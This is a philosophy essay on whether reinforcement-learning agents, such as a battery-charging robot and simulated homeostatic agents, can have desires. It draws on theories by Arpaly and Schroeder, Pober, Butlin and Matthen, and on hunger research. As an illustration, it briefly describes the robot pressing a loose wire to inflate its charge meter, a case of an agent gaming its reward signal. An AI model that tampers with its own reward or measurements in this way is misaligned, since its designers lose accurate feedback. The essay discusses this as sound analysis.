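One reason to identify desire with reward is that rewarding people seems to mean giving them something they desire. If so, a scientific theory of reward should also explain what desire is. Leonard Katz objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that this argument confuses two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for. A reward in reinforcement learning doesn't have to be either, so we might learn nothing about desire from a theory of reward in this technical sense.

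Arpaly and Schroeder have another argument that doesn't depend on the word "reward". If one brain system causes people to pursue tea, enjoy it and keep thinking about it, that system is a good candidate for desire. This argument gives less support to the claim that the robot has desires, because the robot's learning signal causes only some of these effects. Schroeder accepts in his encyclopedia entry that, on a learning-based theory, a creature unable to move or feel could have desires as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. He admits that this is likely to seem outlandish.

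### Whether the robot represents its charge

The theory requires a representation, and a number in a computer isn't automatically one. In the undergraduate thesis *Can machines have desires?*, Tan uses Nicholas Shea's theory of representation to argue that ordinary reinforcement learners meet this requirement. On Shea's theory, a system must reliably produce some outcome in varied conditions, and a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilised that outcome. The system must also contain a component that correlates with something relevant to the outcome, and the system must use that correlation.

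Tan applies this to a program that learned from feedback to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left or right, depending on which way the pole leans. He argues that the program's reward, expected reward and prediction error are all representations. But the theory of desire requires the program to represent the pole for it to desire an upright pole. The prediction error tracks the gap between the reward and the expected reward simply because the program calculates it from them.

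In the battery robot, the meter reading is the obvious candidate for a representation of the charge. It correlates with the charge, and the robot uses it to decide when to dock, having learned to dock from many starting points. The reading can also be wrong, as when the robot presses the loose wire. This is some evidence that it is a representation, because Schroeder considers the capacity to misrepresent the world characteristic of representational systems.

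Many simulated agents have no equivalent of the meter. In Uchida and colleagues' simulation of appetite, the nutrient level is itself the number from which the program calculates the reward, so that number can't misrepresent the level. Keramati and Gutkin's agent is a better candidate because it estimates from taste what a food will do to its internal state, and saccharin can make that estimate wrong. So the argument is more convincing for agents that have to sense their needs or predict the effects of food than for the simplest simulated agents.

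Schroeder adds that desires get their content from the same representational capacities as perceptions and beliefs. This could exclude a sensor that feeds only into the reward as a source of desire. The battery robot's meter is less likely to be excluded, since the learner also uses its reading to identify the robot's current state.

### Dopamine or any reward system

The reward-based theory may allow a robot without a brain to have desires, which it couldn't have if desires were brain states. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes dopamine as the way humans and many other animals implement the reward system, which suggests that something else could implement it too. Pober likewise defines the system by its inputs, outputs and the computation between them. Temporal-difference learning carries out the same computation.

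Tan argues that the theory shouldn't exclude creatures just because they have different neural machinery. But he also relies on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which could support the opposite conclusion. Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different, and Putnam says that it isn't water. Someone could similarly say that the robot's state resembles desire but isn't desire, because its underlying nature is different.

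Tan answers that the underlying nature of reward is the learning signal, not the dopamine that carries it. The comparison with water doesn't establish this, but there is a good reason to accept it. Dopamine matters to Schroeder because it drives reward learning. Pober notes that some researchers doubt that these dopamine circuits compute reward at all. If these researchers are right, a reward-based theorist should look for the system that does compute reward, rather than keep identifying desire with dopamine.

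### A setpoint chosen by a designer

Under Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, whether an agent has a desire doesn't depend on who or what organised it, so it makes no difference whether a setpoint was chosen by an engineer or came from evolution. The agent could therefore have desires of its own even if reward in machine learning is, as Haas (2023) describes it in *The Evaluative Mind*, a way for researchers to communicate what they want the agent to achieve.

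The robot's reward needn't match what its engineer desires, even though she, unlike evolution in the case of animals, has desires for it to carry out. Suppose she wants a clean office and cares about the robot's battery only because a flat one interrupts the cleaning. The robot still gets its reward for charge, and it would go on learning from charge if she lost interest in the office.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a more detailed account of how an artificial system can have goals. He builds on Fred Dretske's view that a system acts only if it has learned to produce its outputs in response to what it detects. This condition excludes thermostats, but Butlin thinks it is too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. The label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture it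 receives next.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN can learn to make a move that earns no points itself because it leads to a position where points are available. DQN has a goal even though people chose the games and the scoring. By the same reasoning, an engineer's choice of setpoint doesn't prevent the battery robot from having goals.

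An agent that has stopped learning may have goals in Butlin's sense without having desires in Arpaly and Schroeder's. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues switched off learning in their simulated animals before testing how they ate, and the animals still walked to their food. Butlin would still count such animals as agents, because their behaviour results from the right kind of learning. But seeing food could no longer contribute to a learning signal, so the reward-based theory seems to imply that the animals lost their desires when learning stopped.

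A defender could compare this to a power cut, which stops a lamp from lighting without changing its wiring. The comparison is reasonable if the learning is only paused, but not if an engineer deletes the code for it. At the start of training, the two views differ in the opposite direction. An untrained robot moves at random, and on Butlin's view it becomes an agent only gradually as it learns. On the reward-based theory, it can desire charge from the beginning, because it is already organised to learn from charge as a reward.

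### Reward computed outside the learner

Textbooks conventionally treat reward as coming from outside the learner. If the agent is only the learner, it receives a number and may have no representation of what the number is for. But Arpaly and Schroeder attribute desires to a whole person or animal, whose brain both computes reward and learns from it. We should therefore ask whether the whole robot, rather than its learning algorithm, has a desire.

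Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. If the same is true of desire, the robot might have a desire under one way of drawing its boundary but not under another. The choice of boundary is not entirely arbitrary, because some boundaries leave out a part that the theory requires. For example, if a computer in another building calculates the reward from the robot's meter reading, the boundary has to include both the robot and the computer to contain everything the theory requires.

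Suppose that a human trainer watches the meter and sends the robot a reward whenever the charge rises. The robot may learn the same behaviour, but only the trainer connects charge to reward. Without the trainer, the robot isn't organised to learn from charge, so on this theory it doesn't desire charge. A dog that works for biscuits is different because its own brain makes the biscuit a reward, even though the trainer decides when to give it one.

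### Food, relief or the setpoint

A hungry homeostatic agent might desire food, a fall in its drive, or being at its setpoint. Tasting food contributes to the learning signal, but in the drive equation it does so only through the food's expected effect on the internal state, and the same food earns a negative reward when the agent is at its setpoint. If the agent desired food intrinsically, this desire would have to disappear after every meal. It is simpler to say that the agent has a standing desire about its internal state and that food is a means of satisfying it.

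Saccharin raises a further problem, because a rat that seeks it might desire sweetness and get it, or might desire nourishment and mistake saccharin for it. Pober discusses a similar case, a woman called Marge who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. The reward-based theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs all along. Arpaly and Schroeder could say instead that she desired things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do.

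The theory of desire doesn't determine whether the rat desires sweetness or nourishment without a theory of what the sweet taste represents. On Shea's theory, a signal represents whatever best explains why the response to it persisted. For a sweet taste this is probably nourishment, since sugar fed the rat's ancestors. The answer is less clear for the battery robot. The engineer installed the meter to track charge, but the robot's own learning preserves any behaviour that raises the reading, including pressing the loose wire.

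It is even harder to decide whether the agent desires a fall in drive or being at the setpoint. Behaviour can't settle the question, because a reward for reducing drive and a reward equal to minus the drive favour the same policies. The reward-based theory is about what happens inside the agent, so we might expect it to do better.

Suppose a meal lowers an agent's drive from 4 to 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. One agent's reward is the fall in drive, so it receives 2. Another's reward is minus one-tenth of its new drive, so it receives −0.2. One-tenth is one minus the discount factor, and with that factor both rewards favor the same behavior over the long run. Arpaly and Schroeder connect appetites with reward and aversions with a parallel system for punishment. On that basis, the first agent has an appetite for relief, while the second has only an aversion to being hungry.

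However, the difference disappears in the prediction error if the second agent starts with an estimate of minus the drive for each state and the first starts with estimates of zero:

| | Reward for the fall in drive | Reward of minus one-tenth of the drive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward from the meal | 2 | −0.2 |
| Estimated value before the meal | 0 | −4 |
| Estimated value after the meal | 0 | −2 |
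| Prediction error | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 | −0.2 − 1.8 + 4 = 2 |

Wiewiora's result on shaping implies that the two agents' prediction errors stay equal throughout learning if the agents have the same experiences. So if the prediction error is the signal that causes reward learning, the same meal produces the same signal in both agents, and we have no reason to attribute different desires to them. If the signal is instead the reward received, their desires differ. Pober interprets Arpaly and Schroeder as identifying desire with the reward received, but the dopamine bursts they appeal to are usually thought to carry the prediction error. Until they choose between the two, we can't use their theory to decide whether the agents have different desires.

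I think it is better to say that both agents desire to be close to the setpoint. They differ only in whether the penalty for hunger appears in the reward or in the initial estimates. The agent rewarded for relief also doesn't make itself hungry to get more relief, as we might expect if it desired relief for its own sake. But an agent needn't represent the setpoint itself. Laurencon and colleagues' agent senses only how far each variable is from its setpoint, so we should say it desires this distance to be small.

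### Desire as expected reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. A desire for juice has to move a monkey to act before it gets the juice, but the reward arrives only when it drinks. He therefore identifies desire with expected reward.

Pober's main illustration is a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Later, the neurons fired when the light blinked and no longer responded to the juice. On Pober's theory, a monkey has a standing desire for juice if its reward system is organised to produce a learning signal in response to cues that predict juice.

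Pober's theory locates a homeostatic agent's desires in the values it has learned rather than in its computation of drive. Before the battery robot first docks, it has not learned to predict charge from anything it perceives, so it does not yet desire charge on Pober's theory, though it already does on Arpaly and Schroeder's. After two trips in the earlier example, the doorway near the charger has an estimated value of 22.5, so arriving there unexpectedly produces a positive signal. On Pober's theory, the robot acquires its desire as it learns what leads to the charger.

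The two theories also differ on incentive learning. When rats trained while full become hungry, the drive equation makes a pellet more rewarding at once, so on the original theory they should desire pellets more as soon as they are hungry. On Pober's theory, the desire grows only when the expected reward does. This fits better with how the rats behave, since they press more only after trying the pellets while hungry. The Dead Sea rats fit his theory only if expected reward can also change directly with need.

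Arpaly and Schroeder deny that desire is expected reward because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that predictions and desires differ in how we use them. If I believe it will be sunny tomorrow and it turns out cloudy, I should give up the belief, whereas if I desire that it be sunny, I should change the weather if I can. The content, that it will be sunny, is the same in both cases and can be true or false.

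This reply works less well for a learned value. If the doorway's value turns out to be too high, the algorithm lowers it, as a person should revise a false belief. But the same value also makes the robot drive to the doorway, as a desire would. Someone could therefore describe the value as a belief about future reward that moves the robot without any separate desire. Pober would need to explain why it is a desire instead.

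The choice of theory also affects how much we blame people with addictions. Arpaly and Schroeder think that drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be, which adds motivation beyond the person's desire for the drug. They conclude that the person is less to blame than someone whose equally strong motivation came entirely from desire. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so this argument fails, though he allows that there may be other reasons to blame the person less.

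### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides for a symposium, questions whether the reward signal should be what an agent aims at. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both corrects the agent's estimates and defines its objective. de Font-Reaulx thinks these roles separate in people. If the signal were the objective, the best life would consist of pressing a button to produce it. But if the objective consisted of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem, we would have to explain how they learned those goals without already having an objective.

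He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value. He compares this to vision, where a signal from the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is. The signal changes the estimate, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal.

In the formal version, an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$. After each step the agent receives an observation $o$, whose probability also depends on $\theta$, and updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule:

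$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto P(o\mid s,a,s',\theta)\,b_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

It then estimates the value of each state by averaging over the possible values of $\theta$. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can also reach the right values under standard conditions, as long as the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Similarly, Keramati and Gutkin's theorem holds only if the animal's estimate of food's effects is unbiased.

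The proposal makes a difference when the battery robot presses the loose wire. Suppose pressing it raises the reading by 50 units, and the drive is the distance from a full battery. An ordinary homeostatic learner gets a reward of 50 and learns to press the wire again. A robot that treats the reading as evidence, and is 90 percent sure that the wire raises the reading without charging the battery, expects to gain 5 units of charge. It has much less reason to press the wire, but it needs a way to learn that the reading is unreliable, which the basic homeostatic model doesn't provide.

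It isn't clear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, and says we could explain the psychology of a man who optimises for holiness even if holiness doesn't exist. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes such a man's estimates accurate. For bodily needs, the obvious candidate is an outcome's true effect on the internal state. A rat that overvalues saccharin is wrong about this effect, which a physiologist can measure.

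De Font-Reaulx's proposal also conflicts with the reward-based theory of desire. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an agent intrinsically desires whatever its organisation makes rewarding, and that it can't be wrong about how much reward it is receiving. De Font-Reaulx holds that the reward signal can be wrong, and that nothing is simply valuable for its own sake or as a means, because every motivation tracks expected basic value. On his view, the robot at most estimates that being charged is good.

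### Action-based and pleasure-based theories

The simple action-based theory doesn't distinguish the robot that learned its route from the programmed one. A more demanding version requires the robot to be disposed to do whatever it believes will get it charged. Unlike a model-free robot, a model-based robot comes close to having such a belief, because it predicts where the corridor leads. Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but attributes something like action for reasons to those that use a model to search ahead.

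If the robot feels nothing, a pleasure-based theory would deny that it has a desire. Against such theories, Tan cites an experiment on hospitalised people addicted to heroin. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless, but wouldn't do so for salt water. They evidently wanted the drug without noticing any pleasure from it.

A pleasure theorist could reply that they had a pleasure they weren't aware of. *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on a philosophy blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, citing the brain's response to sugar and fat in the gut. It treats pleasure as a representation of how good something is for the organism. If that is right, we can't rule out pleasure in the robot just because it isn't conscious. We would have to ask whether any of its internal signals represents how good charging is for it, which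 is close to what the reward-based theorist has to ask about the meter.

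## Whether hunger is a desire

In the homeostatic model, the drive makes food more rewarding when the body is short of it, as hunger does in an animal. If hunger is a desire, an agent with an equivalent drive might want to eat just because it has that drive. If hunger isn't a desire, any desires the agent has must be something else, such as the values it has learned.

The comparison between drive and hunger works best when food is the only need, because the drive is a total across all needs. With $m=3$ and $n=4$, a rat short of 10 units of food and a rat short of 10 units of water both have a drive of 21.54, so we can tell which one is hungry from their internal states but not from their drives.

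In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder treats hunger as a desire that comes from a more basic one. Butlin, in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), denies that it is a desire. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), argues that it is a basic desire to eat.

### A desire that comes and goes

Matthen reports that Schroeder calls hunger a "fleeting desire" that comes from a standing desire to maintain homeostasis and exists only while maintaining homeostasis requires eating. Schroeder attributes the standing desire to the hypothalamus, arguing that systems within a person, and not just the whole person, can have representations.

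This fits the drive equation well, since the value of food changes with the agent's state while the setpoint and the rule for calculating the drive stay the same. On Schroeder's account, the agent therefore has a standing desire for balance, and its wish for food is the form that desire takes when the agent is short of food.

Matthen objects that this gives the wrong account of learning. Satisfying a derived desire isn't itself rewarding, so Schroeder would have to say that the reward is for returning to balance and not for eating. But food is clearly a reward for rats and people, and blood sugar recovers only some time after a meal.

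The delay is less of a problem than Matthen suggests. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent is rewarded at the first taste for the expected return to balance. The mice that learned to prefer sugar they couldn't taste must have learned from something that happened after they swallowed it.

A better objection is that a desire to eat should belong to the whole animal, because it motivates something the whole animal does. Matthen points out that we say "I am hungry", not that some part of us is, and he thinks this is more than an accident of language. Schroeder could agree and attribute the standing desire to the animal, since the argument from reward learning doesn't depend on the hypothalamus having desires of its own. Likewise, the desire to be charged would belong to the battery robot, not to the circuit that monitors its battery.

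### A drive that changes what is rewarding

Butlin separates desires sharply from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and counts this as an advantage over Schroeder's theory. One of his reasons is that experiments on incentive learning show that desires and drives influence action in different ways. According to Matthen, Butlin thinks hunger changes what an animal finds rewarding, which is a less direct role than a desire has.

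We can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. If a rat desires pellets and knows that a lever brings them, the desire makes it press the lever.
2. A rat that has eaten pellets only when full doesn't press more when it becomes hungry.
3. The rat does press more after it has eaten the pellets while hungry.
4. So hunger makes the pellets more rewarding to eat, and the rat's desire for pellets grows only after it has eaten them in that state.

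Hunger and the desire for a food can also come apart the other way, in a full rat that goes on pressing for pellets.

Step 2 has exceptions, such as the thirsty rats that favoured the action for sugar as soon as they became hungry. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, hunger directly affected how often the rats went to the food tray, though not how often they pressed. Hunger can therefore change a rat's behaviour without further learning. Butlin could reply that going to the tray is a response to cues, whereas desires explain actions an animal takes to get something.

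On Butlin's view, the homeostatic drive determines the rewards from which an agent forms its desires, but isn't itself a desire. Suppose an agent remembers how rewarding each food was when it last ate it. It ate a pellet at a deficit of 2, for a reward of 1.52. When its deficit grows to 10, its drive rises from 2.52 to 21.54, but it still remembers the pellet as worth 1.52 and works no harder for it. It works harder only after it eats another pellet and gets a reward of 2.82.

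Some homeostatic agents instead calculate the value of a pellet from their present need. Hunger immediately changes what they do, so the argument from incentive learning doesn't apply to them. But how much they want a pellet would still depend not only on their drive but also on what they predict the pellet will do.

### Hunger as a pure desire to eat

Matthen calls hunger a *pure* desire, meaning that it doesn't depend on another mental state to have its effect. An itch might be both a sensation in the skin and a desire to scratch, but he thinks hunger is only a desire. He also calls it *underived*, because it doesn't come from a more general desire.

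He uses two accounts of desire. According to one, a desire for an outcome is a psychological state that represents the outcome in a way that, by itself, gives the subject a reason to bring it about, though other reasons can override it. Since most animals can't reason, he extends the account to them by replacing "gives a reason" with "motivates". Hunger seems to qualify, because if you became hungry and nothing else about you changed, you would have a good enough reason to eat.

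On the other account, which Matthen adapts from Schroeder, an underived desire for an outcome is a state in which getting the outcome rewards whatever action led to it. The subject then learns to repeat that action when it is in the same state and in similar circumstances. Matthen imagines being hungry in a strange city, wandering down an obscure street and finding something delicious. He would be more likely to take that street the next time he was hungry there.

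In Schroeder's theory, a standing desire is a lasting organisation of the reward system, whereas Matthen's account is about a momentary state of the animal. Two philosophers who hold these views can therefore agree that eating causes reward learning but disagree about whether hunger is the desire.

Matthen says his dispute with Schroeder and Butlin comes down to the meaning of "derived". He thinks a desire is derived only if the subject reaches it by reasoning from a more general desire, as when someone who wants to be healthy decides to want vegetables. Nobody reasons their way to hunger. He takes Schroeder and Butlin to use the word more broadly, so that a desire is derived if any process produces it by applying a general disposition to a particular condition.

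This is a good reply to Schroeder. A homeostatic agent's desire for food derives from its desire for balance in the broader sense, because the equation calculates the first from the second, but not in Matthen's sense, because the agent doesn't reason about balance. Schroeder and Matthen could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about what "derives" means.

The reply doesn't work as well against Butlin, who thinks that hunger isn't a desire of any kind, derived or underived. His evidence is about what hunger does, so redefining "derived" doesn't affect it. If hunger is a desire to eat, a rat that knows a lever brings food should press it more when hungry. Balleine's rats knew this but didn't press more when they were hungry.

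Matthen's account of learning explains part of this result. It implies that hungry animals repeat what brought them food when they were hungry, and these rats had earned pellets only when full. But it doesn't explain why eating the pellets away from the lever made the rats press more, because no press had led to that meal. Matthen could say that the rats didn't recognise the pellets as food until they had tried them while hungry. The desire would then be for something more specific than eating, perhaps whatever relieves hunger, which would bring his position closer to Schroeder's.

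### Three lunchtimes

Matthen also argues from three ordinary cases. In each, it is one o'clock, and he has had only a cup of coffee since waking at seven. In the *normal* case, he notices he is hungry and eats. In the *inattention* case, he is absorbed in a difficult paper, doesn't notice his hunger and doesn't eat. In the *conflict* case, he knows he is hungry but has to go to a PhD examination, so he puts off eating.

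From the normal case alone, hunger could be a compulsion like an addict's, a habit like snacking in front of the television, or something automatic like falling asleep. Matthen uses the inattention case to rule these out. People can snack or fall asleep without attending to what makes them do it, whereas his hunger has no effect until he notices it. The conflict case shows that other reasons can normally outweigh hunger without much effort. He concludes that hunger affects what we do by giving us a reason.

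The inattention case is less convincing than the others. Someone absorbed in a paper may also empty a bowl of nuts on the desk, and may eat more of them if hungry. Matthen could call this a habit, but he would have to show that hunger played no part in it. An experiment could test whether hunger plays a part by giving absorbed readers the same snack before and after lunch.

Schroeder can account for all three cases. In the inattention case, the standing desire for balance is still there, as it is in someone asleep, but it doesn't lead to action. In the conflict case, the desire to get to the examination is stronger.

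Butlin can account for them too. An adult has eaten thousands of lunches while hungry and knows how good a sandwich is in that state. On Butlin's view, hunger's only role was at earlier meals, where it helped to form Matthen's desire for a sandwich. That desire makes him eat in the normal case, doesn't come to mind in the inattention case, and loses to another desire in the conflict case.

The cases don't show which of the three positions is right, because they all involve an experienced eater. The experiments on rats are more useful because the researchers controlled what each rat had eaten and in what state. A similar test for people would use a food they had eaten only when full. If hunger is a desire to eat, they should want the food more as soon as they are hungry, but on Butlin's view they should want it more only after eating it while hungry. Even this test would be hard to interpret,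 because people, unlike rats, can work out that anything filling will help.

### Why a desire would suit the regulation of energy

Matthen also argues from what hunger is for. The body can regulate its temperature partly by shivering, which needs no decision. But to eat, an animal has to find food, travel to it and put it in its mouth, and meanwhile it can't sleep or hide from a predator. Barnacles and corals never face this choice, because they take what they need from the water around them. An animal that moves about has several needs competing for control of one body, and Matthen thinks desires are what let it choose between them. Desires also allow the animal to learn where to look for food.

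Keramati and Gutkin give a similar reason for adding learning to homeostasis, but that reason doesn't show that hunger itself has to be the desire. The body could instead provide information, such as "energy is low", which would produce a desire to eat when combined with a standing desire to be healthy. An engineer might well design the battery robot this way, with a meter reading and a general goal of staying charged.

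Matthen answers that no single fact about the body makes it time to eat. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, in company, and when they believe, even wrongly, that their last meal was smaller than usual. He says that all of these trigger the hunger hormone ghrelin, so he counts the hunger as genuine in every case. He adds that appetite, as a signal that it is time to eat, is useful only for eating, whereas the layout of a room is worth representing as a fact because we can use it for walking, decorating or giving directions.

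Matthen discusses a study of airline crews on westbound transatlantic flights. Thinner crew members wanted to eat when they landed, because they had gone many hours without food. Heavier ones didn't, because it was only about three in the afternoon local time. Stanley Schachter, one of the researchers, was sympathetic to the idea that obese people can't tell when they are really hungry. Matthen thinks they follow a different strategy that relies more on outside cues such as the time of day.

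He suggests that relying on such cues helped when food was scarce, since an animal that eats rich food whenever it can is better prepared for a shortage. This is plausible but speculative, and later research has found problems with Schachter's findings, mainly as an explanation of obesity. The point about mealtimes doesn't depend on the suggestion or on those findings. If people get hungry at noon without being short of energy, hunger doesn't measure how short of energy they are.

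The drive, however, is such a measure. A homeostatic agent can still eat at noon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent is at its setpoint, its drive is its distance from the setpoint, and it uses one unit of energy an hour. It has an examination from noon to three and can eat only before and after it. The table compares eating two units beforehand with skipping lunch, using a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

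| Choice at noon | Drive at noon | After choosing | 1 pm | 2 pm | 3 pm | After eating at 3 pm | Total discounted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eat two units | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Skip lunch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.47 |

Eating has an immediate reward of −2, but an agent that has learned what follows will still eat, because eating leads to a higher total reward. Its drive is zero when it makes this choice. If hunger is whatever makes an animal eat lunch at noon, its counterpart in this agent is the learned value of eating, not the drive. This fits Butlin's view, which separates the drive from the desire, better than an account that identifies the drive with hunger. The example also shows that an agent with enough practice can eat ahead of need without a separate signal like the one Matthen describes.

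### Push and pull

Other philosophers think that hunger is a combination of states. *The mind of the hungry agent* (2020) describes it as a mixture of bodily sensations, pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and changes in attention. The paper argues against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who explains thirst as an unpleasant dryness together with the thought that a drink would relieve it and feel good. Applied to hunger, this account would make eating like taking a pill for a headache. Someone with a headache doesn't care what brings relief, but a hungry person wants to eat, and usually wouldn't be content with a drug that stopped the stomach pangs.

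The paper's own account starts from pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia feel the sensation but don't mind it and can easily ignore it. This suggests that a pain's unpleasantness holds our attention, while the sensation determines what we attend to. Hunger similarly makes it hard to think about anything except food. It also makes food more attractive, so a hungry person feels both a push away from an unpleasant state and a pull towards a meal. A meal may satisfy only one of these. A dull one may leave someone full but disappointed, and a tasting menu may leave them delighted but still slightly hungry.

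Matthen agrees that we don't eat just to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. He imagines a creature that is always hungry and eats constantly, much as we breathe. Eating never makes it less hungry, yet hunger is still why it eats. But he denies that any sensation is part of hunger. Stomach pangs come with urgent hunger, but the mild hunger people feel at a regular mealtime usually involves no sensation in the stomach. Hunger can also be pleasant, as before a holiday feast.

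Mild hunger is a good counterexample to the claim that hunger always includes pangs. It is weaker against the claim about attention, since a mildly hungry person's thoughts may still drift to lunch. Matthen's own inattention case is a bigger problem for that claim, because he is hungry but his hunger doesn't interrupt his reading at all.

Thirst may be more complicated still. Fulkerson (2023) argues in *How thirst compels* that thirst motivates us through various flexible strategies, and that no single mechanism explains its whole force. Its causes also vary. Matthen lists a loss of fluid outside the cells, a rise in the concentration of that fluid, a fall in blood volume, eating, stress, company and the time of day.

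In *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, Kononova (2025) uses "drive" to mean an experience such as hunger, thirst, pain, itch or nausea, not a number. She argues that all drives involve a bodily sensation, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and a motivation to act. She objects to the view of some philosophers that a drive only reports a change in the body, because a report doesn't explain why we are motivated. Others think that a drive only gives a command, such as "drink", which makes the bodily sensation hard to explain. She also rejects the idea that a drive is a single message that both reports and commands, and recommends an account with more than one layer.

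The drive equation is closest to the view that hunger is a report. It measures how far the internal state is from the setpoint and contains no instruction to eat. Under the equation, food is valuable only as a means of changing the internal state, as a pill is to a person with a headache. Two outcomes with the same expected effect on that state are worth exactly the same, whether or not the agent gets them by eating. The bonus that Keramati and Gutkin add for tasty food is the nearest thing in their model to the pull of a meal, but it is a separate term and, unlike the attraction of food in people, doesn't grow with hunger.

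### What the drive would need

If Matthen is right, a drive must motivate the agent by itself to count as hunger. An untrained agent that has just reached a food deficit of 10 has a drive of 21.54, but it still chooses at random, just as it would at its setpoint. The drive affects the agent only when a change in its internal state produces a reward.

After training, the agent comes closer to meeting Matthen's standard. If it has learned separate values for being hungry and being full, making it hungry while changing nothing else will send it to the food. It doesn't need to know that eating restores its balance, any more than Matthen's dog does when it eats from its bowl. Someone could reasonably say that hunger now motivates the agent. But hunger does so only because of the values the agent has learned, whereas a newborn mammal tries to suckle without ever having been rewarded for it. An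 engineer could add a tendency to approach food when the drive is high, but the equations don't include one.

For people, Matthen also requires that hunger be available as a reason. It would be unfair to demand this of a robot and not of a dog, so the robot needs only the kind of motivation that animals have. In *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, Shaw connects simple desires with reasons in another way, arguing that basic desires make us responsive to our reasons for action because of their biological function. The battery robot's drive has no biological function, only a purpose its designer gave it. Applying Shaw's account to the robot would require an argument that a designed purpose can also make an agent responsive to reasons.

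The model also leaves out attention. Matthen doesn't notice his hunger when he is absorbed in his paper. This can't happen to Keramati and Gutkin's agent, because its internal state is always available when it chooses. An engineer could change this by letting the agent check its internal state only occasionally, or by adding a penalty for each check. The agent would then sometimes miss a meal because it was busy. This would reproduce Matthen's behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why hunger gets harder to ignore as it grows. For that, the model would also need large deficits to interrupt whatever the agent was doing.

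The model also leaves out feeling. A drive of 21.54 affects the calculation in the same way whether or not it feels unpleasant. This may not matter for Butlin's purposes, since a basic drive can change what is rewarding without feeling like anything. It matters a great deal if hunger holds our attention by being unpleasant, or if decisions nearly always depend on pleasure and displeasure, as *Pleasure and Desire* maintains. It also matters to Matthen, who thinks that to be hungry is to feel hungry. He accepts that someone can fail to notice the feeling, but not that someone can be hungry without having it.

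The model allows for some conflict, because one bodily need can compete with another, as when thirst reduces the reward for food. But a PhD examination doesn't correspond to any regulated variable. A designer could give the agent a separate reward of 50 for attending. Because food is worth only 2.82, the agent would then go to the examination and leave the food for later. Eating would keep its value, so the agent would go to the food if the examiners cancelled. This is quite close to what happens to Matthen in the conflict case. But the 50 would be a number that somebody chose, like the 100 that the battery robot originally received for docking.
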